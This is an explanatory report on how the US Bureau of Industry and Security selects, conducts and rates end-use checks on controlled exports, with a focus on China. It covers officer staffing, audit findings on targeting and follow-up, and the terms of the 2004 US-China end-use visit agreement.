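# US Export Control Officers and End-Use Checks in China

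## What is an end-use check, and who carries it out?

An end-use check is a visit by US officials to a foreign company that is about to receive, or has already received, an item subject to US export controls. The officials check whether the company is a genuine business, where the item is, and what the company uses it for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the checks. BIS licenses exports of dual-use items (goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses) and investigates breaches of the rules on them. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. A very small staff did most of this work. BIS lists eleven posts abroad for its Export Control Officers, who make the visits, and three of these posts are in Beijing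 and Hong Kong. In mainland China, an officer needs the Chinese government's consent for a visit.

The rules behind the checks are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), found in parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, whose legal authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover exports from the United States, reexports (shipments of controlled items from one foreign country to another) and, in certain cases, transfers between holders within a foreign country. Whether a seller needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use.

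### What a license leaves open

BIS decides whether to grant a license based on the exporter's account of what the item is, who will buy it, who the end user is (the party abroad that finally receives and uses the item) and what the end user intends to do with it. BIS can check this account against shipping records, earlier applications and intelligence reports, and it can refuse the license or attach conditions. But it still depends on what the exporter reports, and an exporter acting in good faith can pass on false details from a distributor, who may have got them from someone else.

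The United States holds that the EAR still apply to an item after it is shipped, so a resale from Malaysia to China can break US law even if no American takes part. BIS special agents can make arrests and execute search warrants in the United States, but they have no police powers in China. Outside the United States, they can enter a company's warehouse only if the company agrees and, in some countries, only if the government also allows the visit.

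BIS is trying to catch diversion, the movement of an item to a user, use or place that the US authorities did not authorize. A trading firm with no premises may order on behalf of a hidden customer. A real manufacturer may take delivery and then resell the goods, or keep them and use them for a military contract. The largest chip case so far involves alleged hidden customers. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to export $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Super Micro to China through cut-out companies in Southeast Asia. One of the accused, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board. These are allegations, and BIS, which helped lead the investigation, presents them as such. If they are true, the companies in Southeast Asia were a front, and someone in Washington comparing the shipping papers could have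 found no discrepancies.

Many controlled shipments do not go through licensing. The EAR allow some items to go to some destinations under a license exception or the designation "no license required", so no official reviews the buyer before the item ships. End-use checks also cover these shipments.

China has been the main focus of the system since October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed controls on advanced computing chips of the kind that train AI models, computers containing them, and certain equipment for making semiconductors. The latest addition to these controls, BIS's interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026), restricts supplies to data centers abroad that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under the same restrictions. It also adds a license requirement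 for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion, but exempts companies with an American headquarters or parent. Under the EAR, Hong Kong counts as part of China.

### Before the license or after the shipment

BIS distinguishes two kinds of check by their timing. It conducts a pre-license check before making its final decision on a license application, to test whether the company that would receive the item is legitimate. Kenneth Juster, then head of BIS, told exporters in a speech that the agency wants this check when there is doubt about the substance of the end user's business (Juster 2004, *Excerpt: China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says*). A post-shipment verification takes place after the item has been shipped, with or without a license. The officer tries to confirm that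 the item arrived lawfully and that the recipient is using it for the stated purpose.

Only a pre-license check can keep an item from reaching the wrong recipient. An officer who can't find a machine after delivery has learned something useful about the buyer, but the machine is already gone. Yet nearly all checks are now post-shipment verifications. BIS counted 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, of which 1,786 were post-shipment verifications and 54 were pre-license checks. It processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, which overlaps fiscal 2025 by nine months, so it did roughly one pre-license check for every 565 applications.

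BIS therefore relies a good deal on its power to restrict a company's later purchases. If it cannot confirm through a check that a foreign party is legitimate, it may put that party on the Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to obtain. The Entity List is more severe. It names foreign parties to which specified exports need a license, which BIS often refuses. A company that wants to keep buying from American suppliers has a reason to let the officer in, even though no American law can compel it to.

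Governments face a similar choice. Juster told exporters in his speech that the United States can be more flexible in licensing when a country gives the access an end-use check requires, but not when it denies access or makes it excessively difficult. He presented the visits as a way to promote trade as much as to police it, since a clean result can support a license that BIS would otherwise hesitate to grant. That was a natural case to make in 2004, when Washington had just reached an agreement with Beijing on the visits. It is harder to make for the most advanced chips, because the United States often does not want those sales to go ahead.

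Export compliance specialists in the United States review shipping records, license files and intelligence to choose which transactions warrant a visit. Export Control Officers make the visits and report their findings to the specialists, who determine the result with their supervisor. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which examined post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong, describes this division of work.

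### Agents in the commercial section

Export Control Officers are BIS special agents, trained in law enforcement, who join the Foreign Commercial Service under limited appointments for the length of their posting. The Foreign Commercial Service is the Commerce Department's corps of trade diplomats, which normally helps American firms sell abroad, so the officers work from the commercial sections of US embassies and consulates. According to an earlier version of the BIS web page, online in December 2020, they report directly to the embassy or consulate where they serve.

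BIS conducts end-use checks under the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. 4820(a)(7). The provision authorizes the agency to carry out the checks but does not require foreign governments to admit its officers.

End-use checks are one part of an export control officer's job. The Bureau of Industry and Security's web page *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* also lists outreach to foreign business communities, liaison with foreign governments and support for wider US government activities in the region. The officers answer questions from companies and officials about export controls. They also write guides to the trade control systems of the countries they follow, with links where possible to control lists, licensing portals and business registries. Some of this work helps with the checks, because an officer who knows how to read a local company registry can more easily determine whether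 a buyer exists.

The same page lists the officers' posts. The right-hand column below shows the countries each office covers in its published guides, which is the closest public equivalent to a map of the officers' regions.

| Post | Officers | Countries in the office's published guides |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 2 | China, South Korea |
| Hong Kong | 1 | Hong Kong, Japan, Taiwan |
| Taipei | 1 | No separate guide |
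| Singapore | 1 | Singapore, Malaysia, Australia |
| New Delhi | 1 | India, Pakistan |
| Dubai | 1 | United Arab Emirates, Israel, Malta |
| Istanbul | 1 | Turkey |
| Frankfurt | 2 | European Union member states, Switzerland |
| Helsinki | 1 | No separate guide |
| Ottawa | None (one Export Control Analyst) | Canada, under countries without an officer |

Export control officers work in US embassies or consulates, except the one in Taipei, who works at the American Institute in Taiwan, which serves in place of an embassy.

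Some of these regions are very large. One officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*, which argues for a bigger BIS budget. That region includes four of the five countries that the November 2026 rule singles out for chip licenses. The fifth, Brazil, is on BIS's list of countries that no Export Control Office covers. Judging by the guides, the three officers in Beijing and Hong Kong also have work outside China, since Beijing covers South Korea and Hong Kong covers Japan.

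### From five attachés to eleven posts

The corps has grown slowly. In October 2004, Juster spoke of five "export control attachés", but only four had started. Beijing and Abu Dhabi already had one each, Hong Kong and Moscow had each gained one during the fiscal year that had just ended, and New Delhi was to get one later that month. BIS completed about 600 visits in close to 100 countries that fiscal year. Four attachés, two of them new, could hardly have covered that many countries, so other embassy staff must have made many of the visits.

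By December 2020, BIS counted seven officers, with offices in Dubai, Beijing, Frankfurt, Hong Kong, Moscow, New Delhi and Singapore. The Moscow office was vacant. Together, the officers covered 43 countries.

The number of export control officers then rose to nine, and later to eleven. Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under President Biden, gave the higher figure in a speech about three years into his term, according to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. He said the eleven officers worked in nine locations and included two newly posted to Taiwan and Finland, which implies that there were nine officers before those postings. He also said BIS had sent an enforcement analyst to Canada, the first it had ever placed abroad. Compared with the 2020 list, the present one drops Moscow, adds Istanbul, Helsinki and Taipei, and shows a second officer in both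 Beijing and Frankfurt, which accounts for the whole change.

The number of officers is also sometimes given as twelve. In June 2025, BIS complained in its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) to Congress that it had "only 12 officers overseas". The list of cities that follows includes Ottawa, so the twelfth officer is the analyst posted there.

### Eleven or twenty-five?

A much larger figure, 25, appeared in the summer of 2026. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the large budget increase he was requesting would let the agency raise the number of enforcement officials overseas "from 25 to 65" (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). A month earlier, *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, had also reported 25 Export Control Officers "stationed abroad", which a reader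 would naturally take to mean officers already in post.

This does not match what BIS has published elsewhere. Its page on the officers still listed eleven positions in July 2026. Kessler had given the same number in March, in a letter replying to a draft of the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which dealt with checks related to Russia and Belarus. He referred to eleven officers and one analyst in ten locations, although his wording ties the count to the audit period, fiscal 2022 and 2023. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June also puts the number at eleven as of 2025.

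The budget history offers the best explanation. In June 2025 BIS asked for 18 more officers as part of a $112 million increase. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal 2026, $44 million more than the year before, or about two fifths of the increase it had sought, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY26 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. Some of that money was for officers abroad. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General wrote in May 2026 that Congress had recently provided funds specifically to hire them. The 12 existing posts, including the Ottawa analyst, plus 13 of the 18 that BIS wanted would make 25.

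Kessler's phrasing also supports this reading. Just before mentioning overseas staff, he described the enforcement unit as growing from 299 positions to 669, and a position in a federal budget is a funded post, whether or not anybody fills it. The unit had 247 positions in the fiscal 2024 budget, so the money for 2026 appears to have paid for about 50 new ones, which could easily include 13 posts abroad. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026) reports that the fiscal 2027 request includes 40 additional Export Control Officers, which matches the planned increase from 25 to 65.

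The 25 are most probably funded posts, of which twelve (eleven officers and an analyst) were already established and the rest were new in 2026. This inference has two weak points. Kessler said "enforcement officials", a wider term than Export Control Officers, which could include other staff besides the analyst in Ottawa. The BIS web page is also an unreliable guide to recent arrivals, so a few of the new officers may have been in place by July without being listed. The page still gives the Dubai office a Sunday-to-Thursday working week, which the Emirati government abandoned at the start of 2022, and still puts the guide to Taiwan under Hong Kong, although Taipei has its own officer.

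It would be surprising, though, if many of the additional funded positions were filled, because BIS has taken a long time to fill posts abroad. According to Kessler's letter of March 2026, three of the ten locations date from 2022. Only four cities on the current list were missing in 2020 (Istanbul, Helsinki, Taipei and Ottawa), so at least one of Helsinki and Taipei must be among the three. Yet Axelrod was still describing the officers in both cities as newly installed some two years later. A special agent has to be recruited or released from other duties, sworn into the Commercial Service and accepted by the host country. Eleven therefore remains the safest figure for officers known to hold a post, and 25 for the number Congress has paid for.

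### About three checks a week

The dispute does not affect the workload figures for fiscal 2025, because that year ended before the new money arrived. BIS attributes about 88% of the year's 1,840 checks to Export Control Officers. That is about 1,620 checks, or roughly 147 for each of eleven officers, which is nearly three a week with no allowance for leave. If one of the eleven posts had been vacant, the average would have been about 162.

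The workload has also risen. BIS completed just over 1,440 checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024, according to its budget request to Congress the following June. The total for 2025 was about 28% higher, with the same number of posts. The totals don't show how much of the increase came from harder work and how much from shorter or easier visits, because a verification at a distributor's office near the consulate counts the same as a search for a machine tool in a distant province.

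The average of 147 also doesn't reflect large differences between posts. An officer in Frankfurt can take a train to a cooperative company in a country whose government shares the American interest in the result, while the officers in Beijing have to wait for permission. In his letter to the auditors, Kessler wrote that the level of checking depends on factors including the officers' access and the administration's changing priorities. He used this to argue against their proposal that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, and objected that a fixed number would tempt staff to rush. The auditors were not persuaded and pointed out that BIS already sets yearly targets for checks.

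Someone other than an Export Control Officer carried out the remaining 220 or so checks in fiscal 2025. Some of these fell under the Sentinel Program, which sends special agents who live in the United States abroad for a round of visits. According to Kessler, the program had two such agents, who went to countries outside any officer's area of responsibility. The number of trips depended on how much travel money was available. In its budget request for fiscal 2026, BIS said it also intended to have special agents from its domestic offices conduct checks in parts of the world without an Export Control Officer.

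Staff from other services also carry out checks. In 2020 BIS said its officer program supported other Commercial Service officers who carry out both kinds of check, and the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General still defines a check as a visit by BIS "or other U.S. government personnel". A commercial officer at an embassy can confirm that a company has an office, employees and a plausible line of business. Confirming that the machine in the workshop is the one on the license is more technical, and the officer may have no training for it.

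Little of this outside help is meant for China. Sentinel agents go to places that no export control officer covers, and China has had a resident officer for more than twenty years. The two officers in Beijing and the one in Hong Kong have primary responsibility for visits on the mainland and in Hong Kong.

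## How is a check chosen, carried out and rated?

Export compliance specialists in Washington choose the checks, and a supervisor there makes the final decision on the result. They work for the Office of Enforcement Analysis, a branch of BIS. The most detailed public description of the procedure is in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (May 2026). The procedure has five steps: targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting. BIS had never written the whole procedure down, so the auditors reconstructed it from interviews with the specialists.

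The audit covered the diversion of goods to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. BIS refuses licenses for high-risk exports to both countries, so the specialists were mostly looking for goods that might reach them through other countries. The Office of Inspector General's later *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) describes the same division of work between specialists and officers, and the same ratings, for China. The steps therefore apply to China too, but the error rates from the Russian cases may not.

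In a hypothetical case, an American manufacturer has a BIS license to ship 40 servers to a distributor in Malaysia. The license names a Malaysian logistics company as the end user and requires the servers to stay in that company's data room in Penang unless BIS agrees to a move.

### Targeting: a search through shipping records

Specialists search databases to find candidates for checks. For a pre-license check, they look through pending applications in the BIS licensing system. For a post-shipment verification, they search old licenses and the export filings that American companies submit electronically to customs. They read these filings through the Automated Targeting System, a customs tool that compares cargo data with law enforcement and intelligence information. *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check Performance* (2020), an earlier audit of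 the same program by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, describes these sources.

Specialists must apply targeting guidelines that BIS issues every year, which give priority to high-risk dual-use items, emerging technologies and regions of strategic concern. Other parts of the Office of Enforcement Analysis also suggest companies based on intelligence, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can request checks. But officials in one State Department bureau told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they did not think they could request a check because they were unsure whether Commerce licenses allowed for them. GAO reported this in a 2025 study of firearms exports.

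In the invented case, a specialist notices that the distributor has never bought more than three servers at a time and that it shares an address with a freight forwarder. The specialist asks the exporter for the paperwork. The matter can end there if the papers clear up the doubt. Otherwise, the specialist submits a proposal for a post-shipment verification for approval.

The Office of Inspector General's May audit found that the selection of checks depended heavily on which specialist was doing it. The auditors interviewed the eight specialists who had selected the checks under review. One searched transactions 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Both approaches were allowed because the guidelines set no search period. The time limit for bringing a civil or criminal case is generally five years, so a specialist who picks a shipment that is nearly five years old leaves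 investigators almost no time to act on what the officer finds.

Most of the eight specialists did not indicate whether they used the guidelines, and one was not familiar with them. The auditors concluded that most specialists "did not know about or use" the document, which goes somewhat further than the interviews support. Specialists learned the selection strategy mainly on the job and by email, and received some updated priorities as printed lists, so some may have been following the guidelines without knowing which document the instructions came from. There is better support for the finding that none of the eight had carried out a risk assessment for their region. They also kept no records of the analysis behind their choices, so a supervisor could not later work out why a specialist had chosen one shipment over another.

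Specialists searched millions of shipping records a year manually, running queries in several export systems and comparing the results in spreadsheets. A senior BIS official compared the job to "finding a needle in a haystack". The query tools could not sort transactions by risk or flag suspicious ones. BIS records its checks in a case management system that was built to track investigations and cannot import transactions from the export databases, so specialists typed the details in again. Some new specialists lacked the clearance to run certain queries and worked from spreadsheets that more experienced colleagues had extracted for them.

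For its 2020 audit covering fiscal 2015 to 2017, the Office of Inspector General interviewed six of the seven specialists then employed and found that their search periods ranged from one month to three years. Specialists had to choose their reason for opening each check from a list. When the auditors compared those reasons with five of BIS's own targeting criteria, the two matched at most 66% of the time. BIS replied that it gave its specialists written guidance. The auditors accepted this but pointed out that each specialist had developed personal methods, in most cases over many years, and that BIS would lose those methods when the specialist left.

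The same auditors found that nobody routinely compared unlicensed shipments with BIS's lists of restricted companies. When they did so themselves, they found more than 1,300 possible matches by name and country. But BIS looked into 40 of these, and in 39 the addresses differed. The other was a potential violation that BIS had already identified.

### Scheduling, and the papers for the visit

After a supervisor approves the check, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. The officer then arranges the visit with the embassy and the host government. In China, the government must consent to the visit. In any country, a company that receives notice has time to prepare.

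Pre-license checks have deadlines because an exporter is waiting for an answer. Under the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must decide an application or refer it to the President within 90 days. *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the relevant part of the regulations, excludes the time for a pre-license check from the 90 days if the request goes out within five days of the decision that a check is necessary and the resulting analysis reaches licensing officials within five days. If the end user or the host government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account in deciding the application.

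The visit for a pre-license check should take place within 14 days of the request, according to GAO. Visiting Sentinel agents rarely make these checks because they have to arrange travel and appointments weeks ahead. The audits cite no comparable deadline for post-shipment visits.

Before the officer sets out, the specialist tries to collect a file on the shipment from the exporter. The May audit by the Office of Inspector General lists the usual contents:

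- a copy of the face of the license, with all its conditions
- the export declaration or the electronic filing that replaced it
- shipping documents such as the air waybill or bill of lading, the purchase order or the invoice
- a product description, brochure or technical specification, with pictures if possible

None of this is compulsory, but the license conditions are especially hard to do without. Suppose the officer in the invented case finds all 40 servers running in a data room in Johor, at the other end of the country. An officer who didn't know the condition about Penang would see nothing wrong. GAO studied the post-shipment checks of fiscal 2000 to 2002, of which 428 concerned exports to countries such as China, India and Russia. It found that inspectors frequently did not know the conditions they were supposed to check, the Arms Control Association reported.

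### What the officer looks for

In a pre-license check, the officer examines the company and whether the statements in the license application are true. In the invented case, there would be no servers to look at yet, so the officer would visit the distributor's premises to see whether it had a warehouse and staff who could explain the order, and might ask to see the logistics company's purchase order. The officer might also visit the logistics company and ask why it needs 40 servers when it has run its business on six.

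Besides visiting foreign parties, BIS assesses them in Bona Fides Information Reports, which estimate the risk that a company poses and are kept on a classified website. Officials at the Energy Department, which also reviews license applications, told GAO for a separate 2025 report on BIS's workload and data systems that they are sometimes unaware that a Bona Fides report exists.

A post-shipment verification checks the item, so the officer goes to its final destination, in this case the data room in Penang rather than the distributor's office. The officer would count the servers, compare the serial numbers with the invoice or packing list, and see whether the machines are switched on and doing the kind of work the application described. The officer also collects evidence, such as photographs, emails and shipping documents.

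A check also considers the company's reliability. *U.S. Export Controls*, a guide from the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, lists among a check's purposes determining whether the recipient has followed the license conditions and whether any resale or transfer complied with the EAR. A missing server is therefore not automatically a violation, since BIS may have authorized the move.

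Much of this depends on judgment. One Export Control Officer told GAO that familiarity with the region's business practices and trade flows had helped the officer spot warning signs. Sentinel agents know the regulations and how to investigate, but they stay for about two weeks and probably do not know the country. BIS also has a written guide to conducting both kinds of check, though it may not be recent. The Office of Inspector General consulted the June 2011 edition for its June audit.

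### Three ratings and what follows from them

After the visit, the officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings. The table shows how they apply to a post-shipment verification of the 40 servers.

| Rating | Meaning | Evidence in the invented case | What the specialist should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The end user complies fully with the license and the EAR | All 40 servers are in the Penang data room, the serial numbers match, and they run the company's logistics software | Nothing more |
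| Unfavorable | There are signs of noncompliance, such as diversion or unauthorized use | The room holds 28 servers, and delivery notes show that the distributor sent the other 12 to a buyer abroad without BIS's permission | Add the parties to the internal watch list and open an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer cannot complete the check | The logistics company refuses to open the data room, or the distributor has left its address and nobody knows where the servers are | Add the parties to the internal watch list and consider nominating them to the Unverified List |

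The watch list is not public. According to GAO, BIS screens every party named in a license application against it, and a match leads to a closer review that can end in refusal. Specialists also use the list to find candidates for further checks. An investigative lead is a preliminary inquiry into whether someone broke the regulations and whether BIS should open a criminal or administrative case.

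Unfavorable and unverified ratings can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the officer finds 28 servers and nobody can produce any record of the other 12. Under the license they should be in Penang, which points to an unfavorable rating. But a check can also be rated unverified when the officer cannot determine what became of an item. The guidelines require a lead only after an unfavorable rating, so a distributor with no records might avoid an inquiry that a distributor with accurate delivery notes would face. A specialist can still refer an unverified case to BIS's special agents, and both distributors should end up on the watch list.

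The officer sends a recommendation to the specialist, who enters the result, a recommended rating and any follow-up in the case management system. The supervisor then makes the final decision and closes the check. At the time of the 2020 audit, the director of the International Operations Division did this, and a rating could change until the director had reviewed it.

The two 2026 audits give different deadlines for the specialist. The May audit gives five days from the check. In June the Office of Inspector General cited a November 2020 BIS guide, which gives the specialist ten days to submit a favorable result to the supervisor and five days for an unfavorable or unverified one, counted from the day the officer's results arrive. The June version is more likely to be right because it comes from a written guide, while the May figure comes from interviews, and because a specialist cannot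 enter results the officer has not yet sent. According to the 2020 audit, Sentinel teams have 30 days after a trip to deliver their report, which also fits poorly with a deadline of five days from the check.

### Missing files and late follow-up

The Office of Inspector General examined 157 of the checks related to Russia and Belarus for its May audit. For 111 of them, or 71%, the case management system lacked the shipping records, photographs and other evidence that should have supported the rating. When the auditors asked, specialists produced additional documents, kept elsewhere, for 79 of the 111. For seven checks, they could find no documents, not even the trip report.

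The auditors reviewed all 132 checks rated unfavorable or unverified but only 25 rated favorable, which they chose themselves. The 71% therefore mostly describes checks that went badly, where an investigator would have most use for the evidence. It is not an estimate for BIS checks in general.

The guidelines are partly responsible because they require the trip report to be in the system but do not explicitly mention shipping records or evidence from the site. A specialist who left out the photographs had therefore not clearly broken a rule. As a result, supervisors often made the final decision from the trip report alone. In the invented case, the supervisor might read that 12 servers were missing but not see the delivery notes naming the buyer, which were in the specialist's email.

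Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had no follow-up investigative lead. BIS agreed that each should have had one and attributed the omissions to a lack of oversight or to specialists taking other action instead.

The watch list had larger gaps. BIS told the auditors that a party should go on it within days of the check being closed. Specialists met that standard in 26 of the 94 unverified checks. They took two to six months in 20, six months to a year in 10, and more than a year in 23, with the longest delay at 706 days. In the remaining 15, they never added the party. Specialists added 19 parties only after the auditors had asked about them. BIS blamed the heavy workload at the height of sanctions on Russia and Belarus. Specialists also failed to nominate some parties to the Unverified List that they themselves thought they should have nominated.

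These delays matter because a failed visit affects later applications through the watch list. If the Malaysian distributor turned the officer away in March and a specialist added its name the following year, the distributor could have been a party to several applications in between without the screening picking up the failed visit. A licensing officer might still have learned of the visit another way.

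In 2020 the Office of Inspector General found similar delays at an earlier stage. It identified 27 checks that nobody had closed, although their results were in the system. Eight were rated "limited", a fourth category that the 2026 audits do not mention. Two dated from fiscal 2012 and concerned exports made in 2010 and 2011. By the time the auditors collected their data in April 2018, the usual five-year limit for bringing a case over those exports had passed.

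Late reporting was a particular problem for Sentinel trips. Only ten of the 39 trips in fiscal 2015 to 2017 produced a report within the 30-day limit. Even when a report was on time, specialists could take months to enter its results in the system. A team visited Israel in mid-November 2015 and reported on December 14, but specialists did not enter the first 17 checks until the end of September 2016 and the last two until that December. The dates in the system were also unreliable. The opening and closing dates were identical in 1,440 of the 3,106 checks completed over the three years, which suggests that specialists often created the record only when the work was over. Managers could not have used the system to see which visits were outstanding.

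BIS accepted the 2020 audit's three recommendations in general terms and agreed to write standard procedures. By 2026 it had produced guides, but the Office of Inspector General's June audit found that these explained only how to enter data. They did not help specialists identify high-risk shipments or require anyone to keep the analysis behind a selection. The case management system cannot alert anyone to an overdue check, so supervisors have to open each record and look, a BIS supervisor told the auditors. The audit also found neglected checks in China and Hong Kong.

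### What BIS accepted and what it disputed

BIS agreed to four of the May audit's six recommendations. It will revise its written guidance, retrain specialists and supervisors, set up a more systematic way to target shipments, and make sure supervisors confirm the follow-up before closing a check.

BIS refused to study the cost of replacing manual searches with automated tools. Kessler wrote in reply that the study was redundant because work on such tools was already under way, "pending available funding". The Office of Inspector General accepted this and marked the recommendation as implemented, which was generous because neither side gave a date or a budget for the tools. GAO had reported that BIS asked for $3.5 million in its 2025 budget request to begin modernizing its information technology more broadly.

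In March 2026 Kessler wrote that BIS would do programming on its existing case management system to help supervisors track follow-up. According to the June audit, however, BIS had no plans to add automatic notifications, because it intended to overhaul its systems as a whole. Both statements can be true if the programming doesn't involve notifications. Until the overhaul, supervisors will look for overdue checks by hand.

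The other disputed recommendation was that BIS should work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. Kessler objected to a fixed number and complained that the auditors had ignored BIS's limited staff and travel money. He added that almost 20% of the checks related to Russia and Belarus had ended in a rating other than favorable, which in his view showed that the checks worked.

The auditors replied that a shortage of staff makes careful selection more important, and asked BIS to reconsider. Their argument is stronger. Having too few officers explains fewer visits, and a surge of work in Washington can explain late entries on a watch list, but neither explains why specialists kept no record of how they chose. Kessler's 20% shows that the specialists were finding some suspect companies, but not whether they were finding the worst ones, because nobody assessed the shipments they didn't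 select.

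## On what terms does China allow checks?

American officers may visit a company in mainland China only if China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) agrees, and MOFCOM decides on each request separately. The procedure comes from the End-Use Visit Understanding, an April 2004 agreement between the two countries' commerce ministries. Its text is classified, so outsiders know about it from American officials who negotiated or used it, from auditors, and from critics in Congress who want to replace it. Access has varied widely under the agreement. According to BIS, China allowed no checks for more than two years before October 2022.

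### The first hundred visits

F. Amanda DeBusk, who then ran US export enforcement, said in 2000 that the first arrangement with China for end-use checks had taken "over 15 years and a number of Administrations" to reach. According to the Commerce Department, the checks began after President Clinton's summit in Beijing in June 1998. The department announced the hundredth check in 2000. The Chinese partner was the Ministry of Foreign Trade and Economic Cooperation, a predecessor of MOFCOM.

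Most of the hundred checks concerned high-performance computers, probably because the National Defense Authorization Act of 1998 required a post-shipment verification for every such computer. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (1999) thought this rule might not be the best use of inspectors' time. The office also counted 56 pre-license checks that officials had cancelled in fiscal 1998, four of them because of difficulty in conducting checks in China. That fiscal year ended about three months after the summit, so some of the four may predate the arrangement.

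A hundred visits in at most two and a half years was a real change from none. But DeBusk also said the arrangement needed improvement, and the department still had a backlog to work through with the Chinese ministry. Checks on chipmaking equipment were more limited than those on computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) reports that China restricted the number and scope of post-shipment checks, so American officials could make only a few on such equipment before 2004.

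### The agreement of April 2004

The End-Use Visit Understanding was one result of a high-level trade meeting on April 21, 2004, led by Commerce Secretary Don Evans, Trade Representative Robert Zoellick and Vice Premier Wu Yi. It was an exchange of letters between the two ministries, not a treaty. The fact sheet in the Commerce Department's *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion* (2004) describes procedures for the visits and a mechanism for consulting on other problems. It also presents the agreement as a way to sell China more high technology.

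On October 4, 2004, Kenneth Juster of BIS told reporters that American teams were making their visits on the schedule agreed in April without "any resistance", and that they had found no diversions. USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), a US government news item, adds that China had frustrated such teams for years before the agreement. Juster was describing less than six months of visits, and he counted the agreement among his bureau's main achievements of the year. His remarks are good evidence that China had started to let officers in, but weak evidence that nobody was diverting goods, since none of the visits was a surprise.

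Two years later, in April 2006, the ministries declared that full implementation of the agreement was essential to trade in civilian high technology and set up a joint working group to meet twice a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006). Their call for full implementation suggests that the agreement was not yet working in full.

However, some of the missing checks were Washington's fault. In March 2006, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Dual-Use Export Controls for China Need to Be Strengthened* identified five licenses for China that BIS had approved on condition of a post-shipment verification. Nobody had carried out any of the five verifications. The auditors did not blame China for the omissions, and asked BIS to have its enforcement officers keep track of such conditions.

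BIS had also promised more checks than it could easily make. Between fiscal 2002 and 2007 the Commerce Department approved 1,466 licenses for chipmaking equipment and materials bound for China, and 903 of them required a post-shipment check, or about 150 a year from a single industry. GAO reported only that the checks "remain limited". It knew how many had taken place but could not publish the number, because the department argued that it would help violators see where BIS was looking.

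### The terms that are known

The fullest list of terms is in a critical review of BIS by the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Michael McCaul, then the chairman, released the review on December 7, 2023 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS*, 2023). The terms below marked with the committee's name come from the version it put online the following month (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024).

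| Subject | Reported term | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | China must accept each American request | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| Kinds of check | Pre-license checks and post-shipment verifications | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| Number of visits | More than before 2004, with no public figure | GAO |
| Paperwork | An End-User Statement from MOFCOM for the shipment | GAO |
| Time limit | A request within 180 days after shipment, against up to five years for checks in other countries | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
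| Officers | One full-time Export Control Officer to conduct checks | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| Disagreements | Consultation between the two ministries | Commerce Department |

The agreement is secret, and the committee relies on one person's account for the time limit, the number of officers and the need for consent. Its footnotes for all three lead to a May 2023 essay by Steve Coonen, a former adviser at the Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon office that reviews export licenses. Coonen was well placed to know the terms, his account is specific, and nothing in GAO's older description of the agreement contradicts it. But he was also campaigning against the agreement. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Completely Failing to Stop Sensitive Tech Exports to China* (2023) reports his call for Congress to force a renegotiation.

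### One officer or two?

The limit of one officer does not seem to fit BIS's list of posts, which shows two in Beijing. The committee also refers to "two export control officers in China" between 2016 and 2021, one paragraph after giving the limit.

The committee's two figures are probably compatible. GAO's staff met one officer each in Beijing and Hong Kong in 2008, and BIS still had only one post in each city in December 2020. Coonen, the source for both figures, most likely counted the Hong Kong officer as one of the two in China, while the agreement's limit applied to the mainland.

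The second post in Beijing is newer than that and needs another explanation. An American official needs a Chinese visa to live in Beijing, so if the post is filled, China has accepted a second officer as a resident. MOFCOM may have relaxed the limit, or it may still allow only one officer to make visits while the other does the rest of the office's work. The committee describes a limit on the officers who may "conduct" checks, which fits the second possibility a little better. BIS lists two officers in Beijing, but that does not establish that the number of visits has doubled.

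### What 180 days means

BIS must request a check within 180 days of shipment, but the visit can take place later. If an exporter ships a machine to Suzhou on January 10, BIS has until July 9 to send its request. The committee's staff obtained data showing that the wait between request and inspection could exceed 100 days, so the officer might not see the machine until mid-October, nine months after it left the United States.

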